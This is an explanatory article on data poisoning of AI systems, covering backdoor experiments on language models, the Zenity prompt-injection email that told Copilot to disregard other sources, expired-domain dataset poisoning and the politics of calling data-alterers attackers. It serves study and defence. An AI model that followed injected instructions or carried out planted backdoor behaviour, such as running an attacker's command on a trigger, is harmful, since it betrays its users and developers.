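# Data poisoning of AI systems as security threat, commercial threat and protest

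## What is data poisoning?

Data poisoning means deliberately altering or adding training data to change how an AI model behaves. Developers collect much of their data from the open web, so someone may be able to poison it by publishing or editing a web page, without breaking into anyone's computers. Researchers have studied the technique since about 2006, at first as a threat to spam filters and network-security software. Governments now describe it as a weapon of hostile states, and companies describe it as a business risk. Some artists, website owners and critics of AI openly use it against AI developers.

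### Where a model's data comes from

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the model does well on many examples. For a spam filter, the examples are emails labelled "spam" or "not spam". For a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, they are stretches of text, and the model is trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training can require more text than anyone could read, let alone vet. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget.

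Developers gather training data by machine. A program called a crawler collects web pages, and a curation pipeline turns them into a training dataset through a series of filters that remove duplicates, junk and other unwanted pages. Some dataset publishers distribute only a list of web addresses, and each developer downloads whatever those addresses serve that day. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One entry describes researchers who downloaded such a list, found domains whose registration had lapsed, and bought them. They counted the incoming requests without serving any poisoned data, and the count showed that people were still downloading from addresses the researchers now controlled.

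Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, fits the model to this dataset. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller dataset to give it particular skills or ways of responding. In a common version, people write ideal answers for the model to imitate. They then compare answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. Developers choose this material more carefully, but they may collect it from many people, and Vassilev and colleagues consider these later stages vulnerable to poisoning too.

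Many systems also use retrieval. When someone asks a question, the software finds documents on the web or in a private collection and adds them to the model's input, without retraining the model. The company that built the model often does not control what those documents contain.

### The definition and its neighbours

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data, by inserting new samples or modifying existing ones. The word "adversary" casts the person as an enemy. Apart from that, the definition requires that someone adds or alters data on purpose, which excludes accidents such as mislabeling a photograph, and that a model trains on the result.

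The alteration can take several forms. In label flipping, a person changes only the label of a training example, for instance by relabelling a picture of a dog as "cat". In a clean-label attack, the person changes only the content, and the label stays correct. This is more realistic when somebody else does the labelling. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware-scanning service, but antivirus software then assigns the label.

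Several other manipulations resemble data poisoning but do not alter the training data. An adversarial example is an altered input to a finished model, such as a stop sign with carefully chosen marks that make a vision system read it as a speed-limit sign. The model itself does not change, and it will read the next clean stop sign correctly. Model poisoning changes the parameters directly, as when someone tampers with a model and offers it for others to download. Model theft leaves the victim's model unchanged. In model extraction, a person sends a model many queries to work out its design or parameters. In distillation, a related practice with legitimate uses, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A crawler tarpit, software that serves a crawler an endless maze of generated pages, is a borderline case. It immediately wastes the crawler's time, but it is data poisoning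 only if its owner intends the pages to change a model and the pages reach a training set.

Prompt injection is harder to distinguish from data poisoning. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text, so it may follow instructions that someone has hidden in the material. In indirect prompt injection, the hidden instructions are in a web page or document that the system retrieves. People also plant false information for retrieval, sometimes alone but often alongside hidden instructions. In another case that MITRE records, researchers at the security firm Zenity exploited the fact that Microsoft's Copilot assistant indexed every email in an inbox, including unopened ones. They sent an email that gave false bank details for a supplier and told the assistant to disregard all other sources. When the user later asked for the supplier's bank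 details, Copilot could retrieve the email and answer from it, without any retraining.

Some sources use "poisoning" more broadly. Vassilev and colleagues classify "knowledge base poisoning" as indirect prompt injection, and MITRE has a separate heading, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, for misleading content or hidden instructions that an AI agent's tools might fetch. Neither is data poisoning as defined above, because the model's parameters don't change. A false document that a model only retrieves stops working once someone deletes it or the search software ranks it lower. But if a model has trained on the document, deleting it leaves the model unchanged, and the developer must retrain the model or find another way to correct it. The same web page can be used in both kinds of attack if a chatbot retrieves it one week and a crawler collects it for training the next.

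### Degrading, targeting and planting a backdoor

Data poisoning can serve quite different ends, and the NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by their effect on the model.

Availability poisoning reduces a model's overall performance until people stop relying on it. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues developed an early attack of this kind on spam filters. They wrote spam containing long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. A filter that trained on these messages as spam learned to treat the ordinary words as suspicious and began to block legitimate mail. This damage usually shows up in routine measures of accuracy, so a developer has a fair chance of noticing it.

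Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on a few chosen inputs and leaves its other answers unchanged. Someone tried to make VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files, misclassify one family of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment) by submitting similar but not identical samples of it. When the target is small, overall accuracy barely changes. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks notoriously hard to defend against.

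A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a phrase or a visual pattern. Gu and colleagues introduced the technique in 2017 under the name BadNets. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a chosen class. The classifier learned to put any picture with the patch into that class. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. In a language model, a trigger phrase might switch off refusals, so that the model complies with any request containing the phrase. Using a backdoor takes more work than other kinds of poisoning, because somebody has to get the trigger into the input after the training data has been poisoned.

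Vassilev and colleagues group targeted and backdoor poisoning as violations of integrity, meaning the model produces what the attacker wants instead of what its makers intended. For generative systems, the 2025 edition of their taxonomy adds misuse, in which someone uses poisoned data to remove the developer's restrictions.

### What a threat model states

Whether an attack works depends on what the experimenter assumes about the attacker. Security researchers state the attacker's assumed goal, knowledge and access in a threat model.

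The attacker's goal is one of the effects just described. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know the training data and the model's design and settings, to black-box, where they know almost nothing and can at most send the model queries. Gray-box covers everything in between. An attacker who cannot see the target model often builds a substitute and prepares the poison against that, and the poison sometimes works on the target too. Access is what the attacker can control, which for data poisoning is some share of the training data, with or without its labels. Other attacks need control of the source code, the parameters or the inputs at the time of use.

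How widely a poisoning result applies depends on its assumptions about the attacker. Nelson and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker, who knew the spam filter's learning method and its training data. A website owner who plants false text for crawlers controls only a few pages and does not know how those pages will be filtered. White-box experiments are useful for showing how much damage a well-informed attacker could do, but they are weak evidence of what the website owner could do. Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning as difficult to mount in the real world and list only a few documented cases.

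### Origins, from worms to chatbots

By one account, Perdisci and colleagues carried out the first known poisoning attack in 2006. Their target was Polygraph, a program that analysed suspicious network traffic and produced signatures for recognising worms (malicious programs that spread by themselves). They sent it fake traffic containing misleading patterns, which led it to produce useless signatures. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead credits Barreno and colleagues, who were writing about the security of machine learning in the same period. Either way, the technique began in computer security, where some of the data comes from criminals with an obvious reason to corrupt it.

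Data poisoning reached general machine learning with *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, by Biggio and colleagues (2012). A support vector machine sorts items into two classes by drawing a boundary between them, and it was then a standard tool for many tasks. Biggio and colleagues wrote that earlier studies of poisoning had covered only simple methods of anomaly detection, which leaves out the attacks on Polygraph and on spam filters. Their attack adds one training point with a chosen label, trains the classifier, and measures its error on a separate set of examples. It then moves the point in the direction that raises the error fastest, and repeats. Researchers call this a bilevel problem because one optimisation, the training, sits inside another, the search for the most harmful point. According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022),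 a single well-placed point raised the error on images of handwritten digits to between 15 and 20 per cent. In this experiment, too, the attacker knew both the algorithm and the training data.

A follow-up, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), notes that poisoning can also affect systems that keep learning from the data they receive in use, a point that soon became topical. The public supplies part of the training data for such systems.

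Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot with the manner of a 19-year-old American, on 23 March 2016. It withdrew Tay after 16 hours, by which time the chatbot had denied the Holocaust and posted a stream of racist abuse. Vassilev and colleagues call Tay the first real-world example of a poisoning attack because it updated itself in real time from its conversations. Microsoft had advertised this feature with the pitch "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (quoted in Fortune, 2016).

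Microsoft's chatbot Tay does not fit the label "data poisoning" neatly, because many of its worst messages came from a game in which a user typed "repeat after me" and Tay echoed whatever followed. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reproduced an exchange in which Tay declined to make an antisemitic remark and the user then turned to the game. Word of the game spread on the message boards 4chan and 8chan. The flyingpenguin blog post *Repeat After Me* concluded that users had dictated Tay's words and taught it nothing. It relied on an analysis by Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student at George Mason University, who traced the game to hand-written rules in an old open-source chatbot library, and it blamed Microsoft for leaving the rule in. Another blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), argued that the dictated phrases entered Tay's language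 system, which could reuse and remix them in later conversations. An article in the AI Incident Database also reports that Tay produced some of the abuse unprompted.

Tay's echoes are not data poisoning under the definition, because the program returned the user's input with no learning in between. The abuse that Tay later produced for other people is poisoning if it came from phrases Tay had learned, since users had fed it those phrases on purpose. Some of Tay's posts therefore probably count as data poisoning, but the public evidence does not show how many. A clearer case from about the same time is Gmail's spam filter, which attackers tried to retrain by sending it millions of emails.

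### Three framings

The three framings of data poisoning differ in who the attacker is, who is harmed and what deserves defending. In the security framing, a hostile outsider, perhaps a rival state, corrupts a system that other people depend on. In the commercial framing, altered data threatens a company's product, revenue or reputation, though a company may also alter its own data to spoil it for competitors. In the protest framing, people who never agreed to supply training data alter their own work to protect it or to pressure the developer that takes it.

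These accounts can all apply to one file. Suppose an illustrator cloaks a drawing before posting it, altering it in a way that people barely notice but that makes a model learn the wrong features. A government analyst could call the drawing contamination in the data supply, the firm whose crawler collects it could treat it as a data-cleaning cost, and the illustrator would call it self-defence.

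## How does poisoned data change a model, and how much of it is needed?

Training lowers a model's average error over all the training examples, including the poisoned ones. If a rare feature appears only in poisoned examples that all show a particular behaviour, the model can reduce its error by linking the two, and no clean example will contradict the link. Zhao and colleagues note that deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of adjustable parameters, can memorise poisoned samples with little loss of performance on normal data.

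### A worked example

Suppose a program uses two features to score product reviews, with +1 for favourable and −1 for unfavourable. The first feature, s, is +1 for favourable wording and −1 for unfavourable wording. The second, r, is 1 if the review contains a certain rare word and 0 otherwise. The score is a × s + b × r, and training finds the numbers a and b.

The training set has 1,000 reviews. Of these, 990 are clean and don't contain the rare word, so a = 1 and b = 0 would score them all correctly. An attacker wrote the other ten, which are unfavourable reviews that contain the rare word and are labelled +1. With b = 0, the program gives each of these −1, which is off by 2, so the average squared error over all 1,000 reviews is 0.04. Raising b to 2 removes this error, since −1 + 2 = +1, and doesn't affect the clean reviews, where r is 0. The trained program therefore scores ordinary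 reviews correctly but labels any unfavourable review as favourable if it contains the rare word.

The same example shows why the number of poisoned reviews might matter more than their share. Training usually goes through the data in small steps. If each poisoned review closes a tenth of the remaining gap between b and 2, and the clean reviews in between keep a at 1, then b is 0.94 after six poisoned reviews, and an unfavourable review with the rare word still scores just below zero. After seven, b is 1.04 and the score is positive. Clean reviews never move b, so seven poisoned reviews are enough whether the set contains a thousand reviews (0.7 per cent) or a million (0.0007 per cent).

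In real models, features share parameters, so training on clean text can disturb what the model learned from poisoned text. Only experiments can show whether the number of poisoned examples or their proportion of the training data matters more in a language model.

### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation

Choosing the ten reviews was easy. In general an attacker controls some of the data but not the training, and can judge a set of poisoned examples only by the model that results from it. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of adversarial machine learning (the field that studies deliberate manipulation of machine-learning systems and defences against it), gives the standard formulation. In slightly simplified notation:

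choose P to maximise L(V, w\*), where w\* is the value of w that minimises L(T ∪ P, w)

P is the set of poisoned examples, which is usually small. T is the rest of the training data, and T ∪ P is the two combined. The model's parameters are w, and the loss L measures how wrong the model is on a given set of data. Training on T ∪ P produces the parameters w\*. The attacker measures the damage on V, a separate set of untouched examples.

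The first half of the formula is the attacker's search, and the second half is the developer's training. P does not appear in L(V, w\*) because the attacker can affect the result only through w\*. This version describes an attacker who wants the model to fail in general. An attacker who wants particular wrong answers puts those answers into V as labels and minimises the loss instead. In the review example, w is the pair (a, b), and V would hold unfavourable reviews containing the rare word, labelled +1.

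Solving the problem exactly would mean retraining the model for every candidate P. Biggio and colleagues came close to this in 2012 because they used a support vector machine, which is simple enough that the inner problem can be solved exactly. For neural networks, researchers replace the full training with an approximation, such as a few training steps. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), another survey, treats most other poisoning methods as rules of thumb for the same two-level problem. Researchers experimenting on large language models often skip the optimisation. They choose a simple kind of poisoned document beforehand, train models on it and observe the effect.

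### The 250-document study

The best-known experiment of this kind, published in October 2025, was a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, for instance 0.1 per cent. If so, large models are harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker has to write more. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough for models of different sizes.

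The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

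The poisoned documents paired a trigger phrase with gibberish to train the model to write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour because it gives a clear, measurable result and because they could test for it without fine-tuning. They had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then measured the perplexity of the continuations, which is roughly how improbable the text is, token by token. A rise of 50 in perplexity already meant noticeably garbled text.

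With 250 documents, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200, but with 100 the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or about one token in 620,000, and 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's. If the percentage had decided the outcome, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest. Model size still made some difference. In the charts Anthropic published with its summary, the smallest model learned the backdoor later and more weakly than the others from 250 documents, while with 500 the four curves largely overlap.

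Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two further sets of experiments. In the first, they took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, much as the review program did. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

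The study has limits. Its largest model had 13 billion parameters, and nobody knows how far the pattern extends beyond that size. The pretraining experiments covered only gibberish and a change of language, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found more complex behaviours harder to plant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that varied between runs for reasons the researchers could not explain. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a chatbot. They also put the poisoned documents into the training set themselves. The figure of 250 therefore describes one kind of backdoor under laboratory conditions and may not apply to protest tools, which are mostly designed for other effects.

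Poisoned text can also do damage without any trigger. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues replaced a small part of a language model's training data with medical misinformation. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that poisoning 0.001 per cent of the training tokens was enough to make the model more likely to write medically harmful text. That share is about six times the one used for the largest model in the 250-document study. Harmful completions rose by a modest 4.8 per cent, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests. Goh and colleagues think one reason is that the early medical benchmarks use exam-style questions, which test recall rather than clinical reasoning.

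### Does a backdoor survive later training?

The question Souly and colleagues left open matters in practice because nobody releases a commercial chatbot straight after pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using a more dangerous planted behaviour, which was to run a command of the attacker's choosing when a trigger appeared. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then fine-tuned each model on clean data until it could work as an agent, here a program that runs commands on the user's computer.

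The backdoor survived fine-tuning. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts. The figure was 51.9 per cent for the middle model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. All three had seen the same amount of clean and poisoned text, so the larger models were more susceptible. With the other kind of trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5 per cent. The attack's success rate was low directly after pretraining and rose once fine-tuning had taught the models the conversation format, so a developer who tests only the pretrained model could badly underestimate the problem.

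These results do not show that 250 documents would be enough for such an attack. In a separate series with the weaker trigger, Hu and colleagues cut the poisoned share from 0.1 to 0.0005 per cent, which left 2,500 short documents. The attack's success rate fell from 20.0 to 1.4 per cent, in a single run. These documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more poisoned text than in the 250-document experiment, where the gibberish backdoor worked reliably. The experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the amount of poisoned text needed seems to depend heavily on the behaviour the attacker wants and on later training.

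Attackers may also poison more than one stage of training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on example answers, some of which taught the models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. This backdoor worked well until the next stage, when training on clean data about people's preferences between pairs of answers brought its success rate close to zero.

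The backdoor remained in the model, however, and became active again when the researchers also poisoned a small part of the preference data. In direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on the preference pairs themselves, the effects of poisoning the two stages added up. In the older method, developers first train a separate reward model to score answers and then train the chatbot to earn high scores. With this method, poisoning either stage alone had almost no effect, but poisoning both usually succeeded, except in the smallest model. Sanderson and colleagues call this the single-attacker illusion, because a developer who checks each stage separately would see two negligible threats.

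The danger is greatest if one attacker, or several using the same trigger, can poison both datasets. When the researchers gave the two stages different triggers, as unconnected attackers would, the later poison dominated. Adding a stage of clean training between the two could also suppress the first backdoor enough that later poison did not revive it.

Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor still worked after training on clean data, while Sanderson and colleagues found that such training disabled theirs. The results probably differ because preference training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes the backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues planted. Nothing in Hu and colleagues' clean data contradicted the link between their trigger and their command.

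### Clean data can strengthen the poison

Adding clean data can strengthen a poison in some cases, according to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers, which contained no German. The requests for these lists all shared a trigger. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 similar ones, which the model had produced without the German instruction in response to requests without the trigger. A copy fine-tuned on this mixture answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts with the trigger and to none without it.

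The dilution effect does not depend on subliminal learning, the surprising effect that lets a model pick up German from lists of numbers. Clarke and colleagues also found it in a small classifier of handwritten digits, which they fine-tuned on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a small patch added and the label "7". The classifier misclassified only 9.8 per cent of other digits as 7 when they carried the patch. After the researchers added 9,000 ordinary, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the fine-tuning data, it misclassified 60.5 per cent.

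In the review example, a program that saw only the ten poisoned reviews could not tell whether they were labelled favourable because of the rare word or because of their unfavourable wording. The clean reviews show that unfavourable wording normally means −1, so the rare word must account for the difference. In the German experiment, a model that sees only poisoned lists tends to connect German with the task of listing numbers. Clean lists break that connection, so the model connects German with the trigger instead.

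Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple regression model. With p poisoned and n clean examples, the share F of the planted trait that appears when the trigger is present is

F = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(d + q × n))

The number q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same task. The constants c and d represent the tendency of training to keep the model as it was, c for the trigger and d for the task. For illustration, the researchers set c to 1,500 and d to 50. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, F is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3 per cent. Adding 5,000 clean examples of the same task raises F to 63 per cent, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76 per cent. The number of poisoned examples keeps F from passing 77 per cent, however much clean data one adds. If q is 0, adding clean data leaves F at 3 per cent.

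The formula reproduces the shape of the results, but it is only a hypothesis about the cause. It does not explain why one of the models learned German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data. The language-model experiments used two small models, and the researchers did not test pretraining. Unrelated clean data did not produce the effect in the German experiment, and very heavy dilution weakened the backdoor again. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which clean data reduced a poison's effect. The effect makes poisoned data harder for developers to detect, because a batch can look harmless when tested alone and still plant a backdoor as part of a larger training set.

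### Getting the data in

All these experiments start with the poison already in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could put it there. They are the researchers in MITRE's catalogue who bought lapsed web domains. They examined ten datasets, mostly of captioned images, that were published as lists of web addresses.

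At 2023 prices, 60 dollars a year would have bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections. That is around 41,000 images in the first and 75,000 in the second. In six months the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test the effect, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 per cent of it, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the picture they had targeted in 60 per cent of trials.

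They searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone had done this and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. Developers also download snapshots of English Wikipedia for training. The researchers estimated that well-timed edits could have put false text into 6.5 per cent of the articles in one snapshot before volunteers reversed them, but expected Wikipedia's limits on editing to keep the real figure lower.

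In response, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, began to publish a cryptographic hash for each image, a digital fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. Carlini and colleagues added an option to the most popular download tool that checks the hashes and discards files that don't match. The check also discards many legitimate images, because websites constantly resize and re-encode their pictures. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three newer datasets still came without hashes, although they were published after the researchers first released their findings. A hash also offers no protection if the file was already poisoned when the maintainer first recorded it.

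Besides using expired domains, attackers can add text to somebody else's site through public discussion areas, where anyone can post. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this route is feasible, but that researchers have to estimate how much of the text survives crawling and filtering rather than assume that it survives.

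### Why poisoned data is hard to detect

The first difficulty in filtering out poisoned data is scale. The largest model in the 250-document study was trained on 260 billion tokens, or 260 million pages if an average page has 1,000 tokens. A filter that caught 99 per cent of poisoned pages and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean ones would find about 248 of the 250 poisoned documents, along with 2.6 million clean pages. Nobody could read that many pages to find out what the attack was. The developer could delete everything the filter flagged, but no such filter exists for poison of an unknown kind. Some harmful data passes screening because nothing in it looks wrong.

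Tests of the finished model can miss poison that acts only on a trigger phrase, because ordinary tests don't contain the phrase and there are too many possible phrases to try them all. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3 per cent for an unpoisoned one. Poison without a trigger is easier to look for if the developer knows which subject it concerns. Alber and colleagues built a filter that compared a model's medical statements with a database of established biomedical facts. It caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful statements, and 81.3 per cent of the statements it flagged were harmful.

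Defenders also have some advantages. Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker must commit to the poisoned data first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. It also argues that attackers have more trouble getting their pages into a training set than writing 250 documents. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command before it runs, which can stop a harmful action even if nobody has found the trigger.

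## Why did researchers come to treat the person altering the data as the enemy?

All the defences described so far protect a developer's model from someone who has altered its data. Researchers sided with the developer from the beginning because they first had spammers and worm writers in mind. The threat model they borrowed from computer security includes what an attacker wants, but not why, or whether the system deserves protection.

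### The language of attack

Researchers kept the same words when they turned to systems that recognise faces or decide who gets a loan. Whoever alters the data is the "attacker" or "adversary", the model is the "target" or "victim", and a model that withstands the alteration is "robust". Within a threat model these can be neutral names for roles, like White and Black in chess. But in ordinary English "robust" is praise, while "attack" and "poison" are accusations, so an author can take sides without giving an argument.

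In *Camera Adversaria* (2020), Browne, Swift and Nurmikko-Fuller objected to this language. They wanted people to be able to post pictures without technology companies analysing them, so their phone app adds a faint pattern of noise to photographs to make image-recognition software misread them. In their example, a classifier mistakes a screwdriver for a quill, while people hardly notice a difference. The researchers whose work they drew on called such patterns attacks, and the team whose noise method they adapted wrote of "malicious adversaries". The survey *Wild Patterns* introduces threat modelling with Sun Tzu's advice on knowing one's enemy. Browne and colleagues found nobody in that field who had tried to make the method available to people under surveillance.

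They call their own use purely defensive, because the noise changes how software reads one photograph and damages nothing. Data poisoning is harder to defend that way because it changes the model, possibly for everyone who uses it. Whether it harms anyone therefore depends on the case.

### A protester and a bank robber

*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) made a broader political criticism the same year. Kendra Albert of Harvard Law School wrote it with Jonathon Penney of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, the security expert Bruce Schneier, and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft.

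Their argument begins with "legibility", a term from the political scientist James C. Scott, who described how states replaced local customs of naming people and holding land with standard records that officials could read from the centre. Machine learning extends this to information that once only people on the spot could gather. Face recognition, for instance, can turn a crowd into a list of names. This appeals to institutions that want to control large populations, and the people in the crowd usually have no say in it. Clearview AI, which collected photographs from the web to identify faces, required people to send it a picture of their government identification if they wanted to opt out.

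An AI system cannot detect people's motives. A face-recognition system, for example, cannot tell whether a person in a mask is a protester or a bank robber, so a defence that stops one also stops the other. In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme to make machine learning "incapable of being deceived". Albert, Penney and colleagues point out that the deceivers could be pro-democracy protesters or academics checking a dataset for bias.

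They also list attacks that could serve the public. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data, which could give someone grounds to sue a face-recognition company. Adversarial examples could let photographers publish pictures of a protest without exposing the people in them to automatic identification. Model inversion, which recovers hidden features from a model, might reveal that a lender's secret system relies on race or gender. Defending a system against these attacks makes each of these uses harder. None of these attacks is data poisoning, but the argument about motives applies equally to poisoning.

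To show where hardening could lead, Albert, Penney and colleagues imagine a contest between a surveillance state and peaceful protesters:

1. The state uses face recognition to suppress a protest, and the protesters put on masks.
2. The state adopts methods that recognise partly covered faces. The protesters switch to clothing with patterns that confuse the software.
3. The state protects its software with a toolkit newly released by the Chinese company Baidu. The protesters wear 3D-printed glasses designed to defeat recognition.
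4. The state gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk.

The protesters end up under more invasive surveillance than before. Albert, Penney and colleagues admit that this may seem far-fetched, but they cite published research for the techniques on both sides. The example shows how police could come to use a general-purpose defence written by people with no interest in policing. It does not show that such research increases surveillance, because a state might adopt gait recognition anyway. The protesters' own countermeasures also contribute to the escalation, so the example is an argument against evasion as well as hardening.

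The four propose that vendors refuse customers with poor human-rights records, decline to harden systems against protesters, and build products that record how customers use them. These proposals come from campaigns against commercial spyware, where the four concede that voluntary rules have had limited success in preventing abuse.

### What 91 papers took for granted

Albert, Kumar and two new co-authors then looked for evidence of what the field believed. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to add a statement of their work's broader impact, including possible harms. In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for words such as "robust", "poison" and "attack". They found 154 papers, 91 of which concerned deliberate interference with a model. All four researchers read the 16 papers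 the conference had singled out for distinction, and two read each of the other 75. They settled disagreements by discussion.

Of the 91 papers, 88 had an impact statement. In 62 of these (70 per cent), the authors treated robustness as good in itself, whatever the system was for. In 11 they did not, and the other 15 were unclear. Views of attackers were less uniform. In 38 statements, fewer than half, the authors treated attackers as bad and defenders as good. In 8 they rejected that view, and in 42 they took no clear position.

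About half of the statements (45) mentioned a negative effect. The most common was a security concern, usually that someone might misuse a published attack. Thirteen mentioned other harms to society, and only five discussed the ethics of doing the research.

Impact statements are limited evidence of what researchers believed. The conference required them, and 58 of the 88 mainly restated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work, which suggests that many researchers treated them as a formality. Someone who wrote that robustness would make self-driving cars safer may have been giving the conventional reason while privately holding a more complicated view. The statements are better evidence of which justifications researchers expected their colleagues to accept. Albert, Delano and colleagues say that their own conclusion depends on the statements being an accurate guide to values.

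The four readers were not neutral either, since three had already published arguments for using these techniques against harmful systems. They drew up their categories after reading the 16 distinguished papers, then included those papers in the results. Choosing between "treats robustness as good in itself" and "unclear" takes judgement, and they give no figure for how often they agreed before discussing a paper.

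The sample also covers only one year of one conference. Browne and colleagues presented their camera app at a conference on human-computer interaction, and other work on resistance appeared at conferences on fairness and computer security. This fits Albert, Delano and colleagues' claim that such work came almost entirely from outside the core of the field, but it means their count provides little information about researchers elsewhere.

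### What the state paid to defend

The same study recorded who had funded the 91 papers. Military bodies had supported 32, other government bodies 60 and industry 28, and many papers had several funders. Albert, Delano and colleagues did not compare the statements of military-funded authors with those of others, so the figures cannot show that the money shaped anyone's views. They say only that funding can influence values and priorities.

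TrojAI, a large US government programme, shows more directly what a funder wanted. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced it in February 2019 and started it in 2020. According to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme set out to protect the integrity of AI systems, particularly those crucial to the intelligence agencies. Agencies often obtain models from outside suppliers and cannot see how they were trained, so IARPA asked for tools that could inspect a finished model and predict whether it contained a backdoor, or "Trojan". A second phase, from 2022, added methods for removing backdoors. The programme did little work on finding poisoned examples in the training data.

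NIST built collections of clean and backdoored models and tested the research teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen. The two most successful approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis checks the parameters for statistical oddities, and is fast but less reliable in large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to reconstruct an input that sets off the hidden behaviour, which takes far more computing power.

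Reese and colleagues routinely call the people behind backdoors "malicious actors". Their survey of threats covers the supply chain for data and models, intrusions into AI services, and insiders, but the report has no section on people who alter their own data in protest. Part of the reason is that a backdoor gives its maker secret control over a model, which protesters rarely want. Another is that the programme came from an intelligence agency, and an agency that relies on a model has good reason to treat anyone who tampers with it as an opponent.

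For most of the TrojAI programme, that opponent was hypothetical. Reese and colleagues write that nobody is seeing hidden triggers in the wild. TrojAI's detectors had found no coordinated attack on widely used systems when run on models from public repositories. The report argues that the incentives to plant backdoors will grow as AI spreads through critical infrastructure.

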